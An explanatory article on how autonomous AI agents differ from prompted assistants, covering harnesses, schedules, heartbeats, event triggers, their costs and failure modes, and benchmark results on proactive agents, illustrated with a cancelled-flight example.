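# What separates AI assistants from fully autonomous agents: scheduling, remote access and self-updating knowledge

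## Assistants, agents and what it means to act without being asked

An AI assistant responds to a person's questions and requests. An AI agent takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an email account and checking the results along the way. Many current products are both, because they carry out long tasks but wait for somebody to ask. A fully autonomous agent would start its own work without being asked, be reachable and able to act wherever its owner needed it, and keep its own knowledge current.

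In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI both released personal agents that they advertise as proactive. How close these products come to full autonomy depends mostly on software the user never sees and on a basic property of the language models inside them.

### What happens when a program calls a language model

A language model turns text into more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the (usually billions of) numbers that training has set. To produce an answer, software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

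$$p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

The expression contains no clock and no link to the outside world. The calculation happens only when another program supplies the text and requests the next token. Producing an answer does not change the weights $\theta$, so anything that persists from a conversation does so because other software saved it.

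That other software is the harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools, stores its files and enforces permissions. In a simple chatbot, the harness does little more than keep a transcript and send all of it to the model each time the person adds a message. This is why a chatbot seems to remember how a conversation began. The transcript has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes windows growing from about 2,000 tokens to more than 100,000. It adds that larger windows do not remove the need to choose what goes in, because models retrieve facts much less accurately from the middle of a long input.

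A session is a stretch of work that shares one transcript. Each new session opens with an empty context window. Unless the harness restores something it saved earlier, the session starts with what the review calls "partial amnesia".

A model outputs only text, so it needs tool calls to open a web page or send an email. The harness lists the available tools in the context, along with a format for requesting one. If the model outputs a request in that format, such as a flight-status lookup with a flight number, the harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model may then make another request or give a final answer, which ends the loop.

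This loop turns a text predictor into an agent, and it can be quite crude. Zhou and colleagues point to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two 2023 projects that put a model in a loop with a task list, stored memory and web access to sustain behaviour that no single prompt could. They argue that many of the largest gains in reliability since then have come from changing the environment around the model. They base this on a reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison, and better models have obviously mattered a great deal too. But the ability to start work unasked has to come from the harness, because a model cannot call itself.

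A trigger is whatever causes the harness to call the model. It can be a person's message, a clock, an outside event such as an arriving email, or the agent's own earlier decision. In the last case, the model outputs a request during one call to run again in, for example, an hour. The harness sets a timer, which triggers the next call. An agent acts "without being asked" when the call is triggered by something other than a person's message at that moment.

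A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends, and its weights hold nothing about later events. Changing even one fact in the weights, such as who leads a country, takes retraining or some form of editing, and Zhou and colleagues warn that all of these methods can disrupt the model's other abilities. The same weights also serve millions of people, so they are a poor place to store information about one user. Putting the new fact into the context takes less work. The review compares this to the difference between recall and recognition, because the model no longer has to contain the fact and only has to use it when it appears in the text.

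### A flight cancelled at 2 a.m.

Suppose a traveller has a seat on an 8:30 a.m. flight and a meeting at noon in another city. At 2 a.m., while the traveller is asleep, the airline cancels the flight and sends an email. Other passengers start taking the remaining seats on later flights.

A purely prompted assistant does nothing about the cancellation email, because no program calls the model when it arrives. At 6:15 the traveller wakes up, reads the email and asks the assistant what to do. The harness then calls the model, and the help may be very good. The assistant can explain the usual rules on refunds and draft an apology to the people at the meeting. If it has a browser and the right login, it may even find a seat and book it. But more than four hours have passed and the good seats may be gone, and the delay would have been the same with a much more capable model.

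### Three questions inside the word "autonomous"

Saying that the traveller needed an "autonomous" agent is imprecise, because the word covers several separate properties. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post for its agents, describes them as autonomous assistants. A single sentence in the post lists their own cloud computer, continual learning from feedback and round-the-clock work on the user's goals. Different parts of the system supply these properties.

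In the example, the agent can start work without a person asking only if something calls the model at 2 a.m. or soon after. The trigger could be an incoming email or a regular check of the inbox. Without either, the agent's other abilities make no difference until morning.

An agent that can start without being asked also needs access to the systems it acts on and a way to communicate with its owner. Suppose the cancellation email triggers a call, but the harness runs on a laptop that has no access to the airline account. The agent can work out that the traveller has a problem but cannot rebook the seat. It may also need its owner's quick approval before it spends money, and the owner won't see a notification inside a closed app.

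The third question is who keeps the agent's knowledge current. An agent that starts on time and can buy tickets can still choose the wrong one if its information is out of date. The traveller may have mentioned last week that the meeting had moved to noon, and the airline may have changed its rebooking rules last month. If the traveller has to type this in, a person is doing the updating. If nobody does, the agent may book a valid seat on a flight that arrives at two in the afternoon, too late for the meeting.

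The first question is what starts the calculation in the expression above. The second is where the text $x$ comes from and what the output can affect. The third is how $\theta$, or the stored text that the harness feeds into $x$, changes over time. Progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others; an alarm clock, for example, starts without being asked but can do almost nothing.

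The opposite case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI added to its chatbot ChatGPT on 17 July 2025. It had its own computer and could handle requests such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, but a person had to make the request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as "proactively choosing" among its skills, but "proactively" there refers to how the system picked its tools once it was running, not to when it started.

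News coverage tends to draw the line elsewhere. The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) separates agents from chatbots by whether they take action. Its example is an agent that receives a message from a coworker, works out a reply and sends it. This example combines two differences from a chatbot. The agent sends the reply itself, and it starts when the coworker's message arrives, without an instruction from the user. A product could easily have the first without the second if it sent replies only when the user told it to.

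An agent with scheduling, remote access and self-updating knowledge could still need permission for every purchase, so the three together arguably fall short of autonomy. This is a reason to consider separately how much permission an agent has. An agent that starts at 2 a.m., holds a seat and waits for approval has still done something that a prompted assistant could not.

### From chatbots to always-on agents

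When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, it responded only to prompts. In January 2025 OpenAI added scheduled tasks, which let users write an instruction once and have ChatGPT run it later or at regular intervals. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs, starting with the Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu plans. Its scheduled tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor something for changes. By then a set time or an event could start a task, but a person still had to set it up.

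Always-on personal agents had meanwhile appeared outside the large companies. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It went through several names before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. The program is free and open-source, and anyone can run it on their own machine. People mostly use it through messaging apps. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with changes to nearly everything from installation to memory and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

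It is unclear how many people use OpenClaw, because copies run on private machines and there does not seem to be a public count. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reported that OpenClaw had roughly 389,000 stars in September 2026 on GitHub, the site where developers share code. It gave 243,000 for a newer rival, Hermes Agent from Nous Research. A star is a kind of bookmark that takes one click to add, so the count shows that developers have noticed OpenClaw, but it could be far above or below the number who run it.

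Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for people aged 18 and over in the United States. In the title of *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta calls it the first personal AI agent "built for everyone". OpenClaw was more than nine months older, so Muse's claim to be first depends largely on the words "built for everyone".

Muse has the one large adoption figure in this field. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on a call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, an Associated Press story. (The same story places the launch in August; Meta's own announcement carries the September date.) That is very fast growth for six weeks, but people can open an account without ever giving the agent anything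 to do. The headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, therefore misdescribes a count of accounts as a count of users. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the launch in the European Union on 7 December.

Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI responded with Dots, which it presented at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) described Dots as the next step in a progression from a chatbot that people opened when they needed an answer, to ChatGPT Work for long jobs, to an agent that stays active after the chat closes.

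According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI at first limited Dots to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans in supported markets, and offered Enterprise customers a test version that was off by default. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Pro starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the company started small because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a small release would help the company and its users learn what people do with it.

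OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers on 2 December, after a trial with some of them in November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treated the move as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta. Plus costs $20 a month, so the entry price for Dots fell by four-fifths in about nine weeks. Ortiz reports that OpenAI credited efficiency gains. The same release brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer. Accounts of the terms for large organisations differ slightly. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots is already on by default in Enterprise workspaces, while Ortiz describes a free trial until 13 January, when the default changes. A user count for Dots does not seem to be public.

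### Mature, partial and missing

Launch dates and the number of accounts show who can get an agent, but they are poor evidence of how well it does any of the three things full autonomy requires. A rough three-level scale is more useful for judging that.

A capacity is mature if companies sell it to the general public and it fails only in ordinary engineering ways, such as a server going down, a login expiring or a notification arriving late. Engineers know how to find and repair such faults, and the user doesn't need to check every result.

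A capacity is partial if it has shipped but has measured gaps that a person must cover. For example, an agent that rebooks cancelled flights and picks a sensible seat nine times in ten would be useful, but its capacity would be partial because the traveller would have to check all ten bookings to find the bad one.

A capacity counts as missing if nobody can buy or install a product that has it, even if researchers have demonstrated it in a laboratory.

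The ratings apply to capacities, so one product can have several. Muse or Dots might combine a mature timer with a partial ability to decide what deserves attention when the timer fires. Popularity doesn't determine the ratings, since ten million people can hold accounts with an agent whose work they have to check. The line between mature and partial depends more on the kind of failure than on how often it happens. A timer that goes off late once in a thousand nights has an ordinary fault, but an agent that buys a ticket for the wrong day just as rarely has a gap, because the purchase looks like all the others and only a person who reads the ticket will catch the mistake.

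## How schedules and events start an agent's work

The traveller whose airline cancelled the flight at 2 a.m. needed software that would call the model while nobody was awake to type. A harness can do this with a scheduled task, an event trigger such as an arriving email, or a heartbeat, which wakes the agent regularly to check whether anything needs doing.

Scheduled tasks are much older than language models. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists one-off times, fixed intervals and cron expressions, a compact Unix notation in which `0 7 * * *` means 7 a.m. every day. Cron expressions can be easy to misread. For example, `0 9 15 * 1` runs at 9 a.m. on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month, not only when the 15th is a Monday.

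Most owners can avoid the notation by asking the agent in ordinary words. Under the procedure in OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent offers to schedule a job that a person keeps requesting, restates the time and task in plain language, and creates the job only after the person agrees. It then runs the job once right away, so the person sees real output before the first scheduled run, and removes the job if that run fails.

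A scheduled run also needs context, and designers can choose how much. OpenAI's *Automations* describes two types of automation in Codex, the company's coding agent. A thread automation returns to the same conversation each time, which suits a half-finished job. A standalone automation starts fresh each time, so the model has less text to process but no information about earlier runs unless the harness supplies it.

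Event triggers start a run when another system sends a signal. For new mail, OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends a plugin that filters by sender before starting a run. For other services, it recommends webhooks, which are web addresses where the harness accepts incoming requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can react to events on GitHub. In one of Anthropic's examples, merging a change to a software library starts a run that makes the same change in a matching library in another language.

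With an email trigger, the harness would call the model almost as soon as the cancellation arrived, provided the filter allowed the airline's address. But airlines don't usually send an email when a seat opens on the 7:10 flight, so the agent has to keep checking for one.

### One heartbeat, step by step

In July 2026, OpenClaw's harness had a "heartbeat" that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and told the model to read a checklist file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. By November, the heartbeat had become an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the job still usually runs every 30 minutes, but the checklist is now in the job's "scratch", a private note stored with it. The running software no longer reads `HEARTBEAT.md`.

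Suppose the job falls due at 2:20, twenty minutes after the cancellation email. The scheduler is part of the Gateway, the OpenClaw program that has to stay running for any of this to work. Before calling a model, the scheduler runs a few simple checks. It skips the run if 2:20 falls outside any active hours the owner has set, and waits if the agent is busy. It also skips the run if the checklist is empty, although a job that has never had a checklist still runs.

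The harness then gives the model the job's instruction, the checklist and, because the default job runs in the agent's main conversation, the history of that conversation. The history serves as memory. If the traveller mentioned last week that the meeting had moved to noon, the model can use that message if it is still in the history. The checklist can be very short. One line in OpenClaw's July example reads "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?"

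The harness calls the model, which cannot see the inbox yet. The model requests unread mail, and the harness fetches the messages and adds them to the context, including the cancellation. From then on, the run uses the same tool loop as one started by a typed request. The model may search for later flights or just write an alert, which the harness sends to the owner as a direct message.

On most nights there is no such email. The model then outputs `NO_REPLY` and the harness sends nothing. Without this signal, the owner would get 48 messages a day, nearly all reporting that nothing had happened.

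The July version used `HEARTBEAT_OK` instead. If the marker came at the start or end of a reply, OpenClaw removed it and discarded the rest when 300 characters or fewer remained. If a model had written the marker and then added one line about a cancelled flight, that line would have been lost. By default, OpenClaw also sent heartbeat messages to no outside channel, so an agent could have found the cancellation at 2:20 without notifying an owner who had not picked a destination.

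### What regular checking costs

A 30-minute heartbeat starts 48 runs a day. Five separate half-hourly jobs, such as those for email, calendar, flights, bills and deliveries, start 240.

The delay is also easy to work out. Let the interval be $T$ minutes, and let an event arrive at a random moment, $u$ minutes after the last check. It waits $T-u$ minutes for the next one, so the average wait is

$$\bar{W} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-u)\,du = \frac{T}{2}$$

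With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, an event waits an average of 15 minutes, and at worst 30, before the agent checks for it. Running five jobs does not shorten the wait if each one checks something different.

If a run reads $n$ tokens at a price of $p$ per token, the daily cost is

$$C = \frac{1440}{T}\,n\,p$$

The cost multiplied by the average wait is $720\,n\,p$, whatever the interval. Halving the wait therefore doubles the cost, unless the owner makes each run smaller or cheaper.

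By OpenClaw's estimate, a heartbeat that rereads the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, while one that starts in a fresh session uses about 2,000 to 5,000. The table assumes 5,000 tokens for fresh sessions and a price of $2 per million input tokens. Prices differ widely between models, so readers can scale the last column accordingly.

| Design | Model runs a day | Average wait | Input tokens a day | Cost a day (US dollars) |
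|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly heartbeat, full history | 48 | 15 minutes | 4.8 million | 9.60 |
| Half-hourly heartbeat, fresh session | 48 | 15 minutes | 240,000 | 0.48 |
| Five half-hourly jobs, fresh sessions | 240 | 15 minutes | 1.2 million | 2.40 |
| Five-minute heartbeat, fresh session | 288 | 2.5 minutes | 1.44 million | 2.88 |

These estimates leave out the cost of the text the model writes and any discount for rereading the same text. They are probably low for runs that find something, because the harness sends the context again after every tool call. Under this assumption, input for a full-history heartbeat would cost about $288 a month, against about $14 for a fresh-session heartbeat. Five small jobs cost a quarter as much as one heartbeat that includes the whole conversation, despite making five times as many runs. But in a small run, the model no longer sees the message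 about the noon meeting unless somebody has copied it into the checklist.

The checks that take the least compute don't use a model. In OpenClaw, a job can have a condition script, a short program that checks something and compares the result with the previous one. The harness calls the model only if the script reports a change, so it makes no model calls on days when nothing changes. These scripts can run as often as every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and at that rate they detect a change after 15 seconds on average. This works well for checking whether a flight's status has changed, but it is much harder to write a script that identifies urgent emails.

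OpenClaw also looks for jobs that don't need a model. If an agent decides only by comparing one number with a limit, the software checks past runs against a simple script. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the record must include both an alert and a quiet run, followed by at least four more runs that agree with the script. OpenClaw then offers to switch the owner's job to the script.

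Event triggers avoid the trade-off between waiting and cost because the number of runs depends on the number of events, but they aren't always cheaper than scheduled runs. If an inbox receives 100 emails a day and each one triggers a run, the agent runs about twice as often as it would with a half-hourly heartbeat. Harnesses can reduce the number of runs by grouping events. When OpenClaw watches another program's output, it collects lines until there is a short pause, and anything that arrives during a run goes into the next batch.

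### From a phone notification to a prepared proposal

A raw event is often a poor instruction. The cancellation email names a flight and perhaps a refund page, but it contains nothing about the meeting. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team describes a way to fill this gap in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which covers an agent that operates phones, computers and browsers through their screens and through typed commands. The report defines a task as

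$$\tau = (I, \mathcal{E}_\tau)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction and $\mathcal{E}_\tau$ is the set of devices and services available. When nobody has given an instruction, the harness has to produce $I$ itself.

The harness starts from phone notifications rather than continuous recording of the screen or microphone, because notifications are lightweight, arrive when something has just happened, and come under permissions the user sets for each app. They are incomplete, since they include only what the app's maker chose to report, so the harness treats each one as a clue and looks up more when it needs to.

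The report's own example is a cancelled flight, so its pipeline closely fits the traveller's case. At 2 a.m. the airline's app posts a notification. The harness processes notifications in short batches, discards the irrelevant ones and turns the useful ones into structured events. This event would record the airline as its source, along with the flight number, the time, a high urgency and the available actions, such as rebooking.

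Next, the harness looks for the "affair" to which the event belongs. This is the report's term for a stored record of something that unfolds over several days and several apps. Here the affair is the trip, and it might already contain the hotel booking and the noon meeting, each with the message that supports it. The harness adds the cancellation to this record and marks the missing seat as unresolved. A message from the hotel an hour later would go into the same record rather than start a separate job.

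The model then reasons about the whole trip and works out that the traveller needs to be in the other city before noon, which is a more useful goal than "find another flight". The harness can propose a task immediately, put it on a to-do list or drop it (the next section covers how well agents make this choice). For a task it keeps, it may first do low-risk preparation, such as searching later flights and trains, comparing arrival times and checking the refund. The traveller then gets a card with options to accept or reject.

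Bookings, payments and messages to other people still need the user's confirmation. In the 2 a.m. case, the trigger cuts the delay before work starts from more than four hours to perhaps a few minutes, but the traveller is still asleep. Unless the phone wakes them or they have agreed to a purchase in advance, the card waits until 6:15, so they save the search time but may still lose the seat.

The evidence for this pipeline is thin. The report gives strong results for carrying out tasks, including a 92.2% success rate on more than 400 tasks on real phones, but the agent was given an instruction for each one. For the proactive part, the report offers only two worked examples, a morning briefing and the flight. These show that the parts can work together, but not how often the harness attaches an event to the wrong trip or misses it.

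### Runs that schedule the next run

A fixed interval between checks rarely stays suitable for long. If an agent finds two possible flights at 2:25, it might need to check the seats again in ten minutes, while an hour would be enough on an ordinary night. Some harnesses let the model choose the interval.

In OpenClaw, a run can call the automations tool with the action `next_check` and a delay such as 30 minutes. The owner sets a minimum and a maximum, and the harness quietly moves any proposal outside those limits to the nearest one:

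$$t_{\text{next}} = t_{\text{end}} + \min\big(\max(d, d_{\min}),\, d_{\max}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the delay the model requested and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the time the run finished successfully. With a minimum delay of 15 minutes and a maximum of 4 hours, the traveller's agent would request 10 minutes and get 15.

Claude Code has a similar feature for repeated prompts. The model picks a delay between one minute and one hour, and the program prints it and the reason. Anthropic suggests short waits while a software build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. The model can also end the loop when the job is done.

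A chain of this kind can end if a single run fails to set the next timer. OpenClaw keeps the job's normal schedule in place, so the next regular check still happens if a run proposes nothing, and it ignores proposals from failed runs. Claude Code has less protection. If a run neither continues nor stops the loop, the program schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if that run sets no timer either. A loop in a background session also stops if its process is not running when the next wake-up is due.

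The opposite failure is a chain that keeps running after everyone has forgotten it. Claude Code's session loops expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can keep using tokens.

OpenClaw also experimented with inferring follow-ups from conversations, without an explicit request for a timer. It removed the experiment in version 2026.8.1 and now tells people who want a reminder to create an explicit job, which has a visible schedule that the owner can inspect and delete. The documentation gives no reason for the removal.

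### Missed, repeated and overlapping runs

Unattended software can fail in ways that a person at the keyboard would notice at once, and the simplest is that the machine is off. Claude's desktop app runs local tasks only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so a task scheduled for 2 a.m. won't run on time if the laptop is closed. When the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days and starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time of each task, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes the same policy for the company's coding agent, Cortex Code. OpenClaw also catches up by default, but an owner can set it to skip missed recurring runs. Cloud tasks mostly avoid the problem because they don't need the owner's computer.

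Catching up on missed jobs can mean running them too late. Anthropic warns that a job set for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m., and advises writing time limits into the instruction, such as telling the agent to skip a review after 5 p.m. The traveller's instruction to "find me a flight before the meeting" becomes useless or even harmful if it first runs in the afternoon. A good instruction would include the date and the deadline.

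Deciding whether to repeat an interrupted job is harder. If the machine crashes around the time an agent buys a ticket, the harness may have no record of whether the purchase went through. Running the job again could buy a second ticket, but not running it could leave the traveller without one. A scheduler's designers have to choose which mistake to risk. Hermes Agent runs each occurrence of a recurring job at most once, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. OpenClaw retries some interrupted agent jobs once and asks the model to check what the earlier run had already done, but it does not automatically rerun jobs that may already have delivered a result. It does not guarantee that an interrupted action happens exactly once.

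The traveller could even cause the duplicate purchase. OpenClaw records separately whether a job did its work and whether the message about it arrived. If a one-off job bought the ticket but the confirmation message failed, switching the job back on repeats the purchase rather than just resending the message.

Alerts can also repeat. OpenClaw dropped its filter for duplicate heartbeat messages when it turned heartbeats into ordinary jobs. A heartbeat that reports the cancellation at 2:20 may report it again at 2:50 unless the checklist or a condition script tracks what the owner already knows.

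Agents mostly use queues and locks to manage overlapping jobs. Hermes checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and holds a lock while it works, so a second pass cannot begin before the first has finished. Claude's desktop app skips a run if the previous run of the same task is still going. OpenClaw runs up to eight jobs at once, or up to 16 if the machine has enough free memory, but a job tied to a conversation waits until that conversation is idle. A job set to run only when the whole agent is idle may never run if the agent stays busy.

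Quiet hours are easy to set up, but they can delay urgent checks. If the owner limits the heartbeat to between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., the daily runs fall from 48 to 28 and no messages arrive at night. But OpenClaw skips recurring checks outside the window, so the agent would first look at the cancellation email at about 8:00, half an hour before the original departure. The prompted assistant in the earlier example got the question at 6:15. It would be better to let the agent check all night and restrict only its messages, with an exception for emergencies.

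Silence is the most awkward symptom because a healthy heartbeat is usually silent too, so a check that has stopped working can look the same as one that found nothing to report. OpenClaw's guidance for condition scripts is therefore to let errors show up as errors and never report them as "no change". After each consecutive failure, the scheduler waits longer before trying again, from 30 seconds up to an hour. *Automation & Integrations*, an unofficial guide, says that OpenClaw disables a job after ten consecutive failures, and gives the command to turn it back on. A heartbeat disabled this way stays off if its owner misses the failure notice.

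### Starting is the mature part

Starting a run at a set time is mature by the standard given earlier, because ordinary customers can buy it and it fails for reasons engineers have dealt with for decades, such as sleeping laptops, crashed processes and badly written cron expressions. Heartbeats add only a checklist and a way to stay silent, so starting one is mature too. Event triggers are mature where the other service sends a reliable signal, as email and GitHub do. Turning any phone notification into a sensible task is partial at best, and the published evidence still consists of two examples.

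The main reason for caution is that a retried run might make the same purchase twice. This is an ordinary engineering fault, but a better timer won't fix it, because the booking system has to detect that the second request is a repeat. Until it does, it makes sense to let unattended runs search and prepare freely, but to require a check of existing bookings before spending money on any run that might be a retry.

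A run that starts on time may also fail to finish its task. OpenClaw's instructions for isolated scheduled runs state that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and that the final reply has to be the finished work, not a question (OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*). Claude's desktop tasks can stall on a permission prompt until somebody answers it.

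## How agents decide to do work nobody requested

A heartbeat can call the model at 2:20 a.m. with a one-line checklist that mentions urgent email but not flights or the noon meeting. The model has to notice the flight cancellation, recognize that it matters, and decide whether to write an alert, prepare some options or buy a ticket. Current agents are much less reliable at this than at starting on time.

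### What counts as proactive

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that aims to address a user's needs, problems or opportunities without an explicit request.

Under this definition, most scheduled tasks are not proactive. If an owner requests a daily weather report for 7 a.m., a clock starts each run, but the owner asked for the report. Long unsupervised work doesn't qualify either. A coding agent may spend six hours on a bug without asking a question. That takes considerable autonomy within the task, but the agent is still doing only what somebody asked for.

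An agent can also do proactive work during a run that a person started. In one example from Oh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a parsing error, and the agent also finds and repairs a separate defect in the same program without being asked.

The definition leaves open how specific a request must be. A user who writes "Check for urgent email" has made a request of sorts, but has not asked the agent to compare later flights with a meeting time.

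### Five choices behind an unrequested action

Oh and colleagues describe proactive help along five dimensions. The table applies them to the cancelled flight.

| Dimension | Options | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Help with the current task or with a separate one | Separate, since the traveller is asleep and has no task open |
| Anticipation horizon | Needed now, later in the current active period, or after it | By 6:15 for a list of options, sooner if seats are selling out |
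| Activation trigger | A user's request, an outside event, or the agent's own review | The airline's email, or a heartbeat that finds it |
| Processing timing | While the user is active ("interaction time") or between active periods ("sleep time") | Sleep time, in this case literally |
| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Search for flights, offer a choice, or book one |

An agent can prepare, by gathering material without showing it to anyone or changing anything; suggest, by presenting its work for review; or execute, by acting without further confirmation. How far an agent should go depends on the person and the task. A developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application itself.

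Processing timing is probably the least familiar of the five. Many earlier systems decided only whether help was worth an interruption. Oh and colleagues add the option of doing the work later. In their main example, an agent notices at 9 p.m. that a research paper lacks some experiments and a summary. The researcher is busy, and the main experiments are using the graphics processors. The agent waits until the machines are free at night, runs the missing experiments, and presents the summary for review when the researcher is next working.

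### Observing, proposing and executing

One design avoids the question of depth by always stopping at a suggestion. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant with two parts. In observe mode, the assistant receives notifications and a record of what the user does in a set of phone-like apps. It can read information but not change it, and it ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. For example, if it sees a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's message about running out of soap, it might offer to add soap to the list.

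If the user accepts, the assistant switches to execute mode. The proposal becomes its task, and the assistant gets full access to all the apps in the scenario. It works alone, sends a message when it has finished or found the task impossible, and goes back to observing. If the user declines, the assistant returns to observing without changing anything.

The researchers tested seven models on 143 scenarios, four times each. Another model, GPT-5-mini, simulated the user and had to move through the apps one screen at a time, as people do, while the assistant could call any function directly. Each run lasted at most ten turns.

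Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash did best, each achieving the user's goal in about 42% of runs. Sonnet made a proposal in 12.8% of turns, and the user accepted 78.2% of its proposals. Gemini made one in 19.1% of turns and had 67.1% accepted, so it interrupted the user about 50% more often for about the same success rate. GPT-5 made proposals most often, in 28.1% of turns, and succeeded in 37.4% of runs.

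A simple calculation shows why acceptance matters. Suppose a proposal takes $c$ minutes to read and judge, saves $s$ minutes if the user accepts it, and has a probability $a$ of acceptance. It is worth sending on average only if

$$a\,s > c$$

If each proposal takes two minutes to read, each accepted proposal from Sonnet would have to save about 2.6 minutes for the user to break even. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose user accepted 17.6% of proposals, each would have to save about 11 minutes. Both figures assume that accepted work is done correctly, but it often was not.

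Sonnet succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios and in all four runs in 18.2%. If every scenario had been equally hard and each run independent, a 42% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 89% of scenarios and four in about 3%. So the failures were concentrated in some scenarios. Sonnet failed all four runs in about 39% of scenarios, and its results varied from run to run in another 43% or so. An owner would find it hard to predict which kind of scenario they were facing.

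Many of the rejected or ignored proposals came too early. The simulated user saw shortened notifications, while the assistant received the full text, so the assistant could propose a meeting based on an email the user had not opened. The user then often ignored the proposal and went to read the email. This happened with 74.7% of Gemma's proposals and 17.8% of Sonnet's.

Small models also had trouble carrying out good ideas. The user accepted 63.7% of Qwen 3 4B's proposals, but it succeeded in only 18.5% of runs. Nathani and colleagues suggest using a small model on the phone to observe and a larger one to execute, but they did not test this combination. All seven models are old by December 2026 standards, so current products would probably score higher.

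### Several simulated days with an agent

Oh and colleagues built a harder test, Proactivity-Gym, in which the agent also has to choose how far to go and what can wait. It has 124 tasks across 10 scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. Events depend on what the agent did earlier.

In one scenario, a user, Jordan, asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent answers the question, works out from Jordan's records that the laptop needs a £10 cable, and schedules a stock check. On Tuesday, Jordan has a 20-minute phone session, which is too short for both a 10-minute purchase review and a 20-minute warranty discussion. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase now and move the warranty discussion to Sunday. Later the wrong cable arrives, and then the monitor's price falls by £15, which may entitle Jordan to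 a refund.

Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they want to delegate. In the monitor scenario, the "Reviewer" wants to approve every step from saving the purchase plan onwards. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also allows the £160 purchase. All three want to approve any claim for a replacement or refund.

The researchers ran nine models in three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex). Not every model ran in every harness, which left 23 combinations. Each went through every scenario and persona three times, for 90 runs per combination.

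The task capability score, from 0 to 100, covers whether the agent found the need and did the work well. The depth score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent prepared, suggested or executed as the user preferred. For timing, each scenario contains one moment when two tasks compete, and the agent gets credit only if it makes both decisions correctly:

$$\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{now}_r = 1 \ \text{and}\ \text{later}_r = 1\right]$$

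Here $R$ is the set of runs, $\text{now}_r$ is 1 if the agent chose to address the urgent task immediately, and $\text{later}_r$ is 1 if it explicitly put off the other task.

The table gives each model's average across the harnesses it ran in. The last column covers only OpenClaw, the one harness that ran both the GPT and Claude models.

| Model | Task capability | Timing (%) | Preferred depth (%) | Timing in OpenClaw (%) |
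|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 50.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8 | 51.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8 | 46.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7 | 46.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3 | 47.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.8 | 2.4 | 45.3 | 2.2 |
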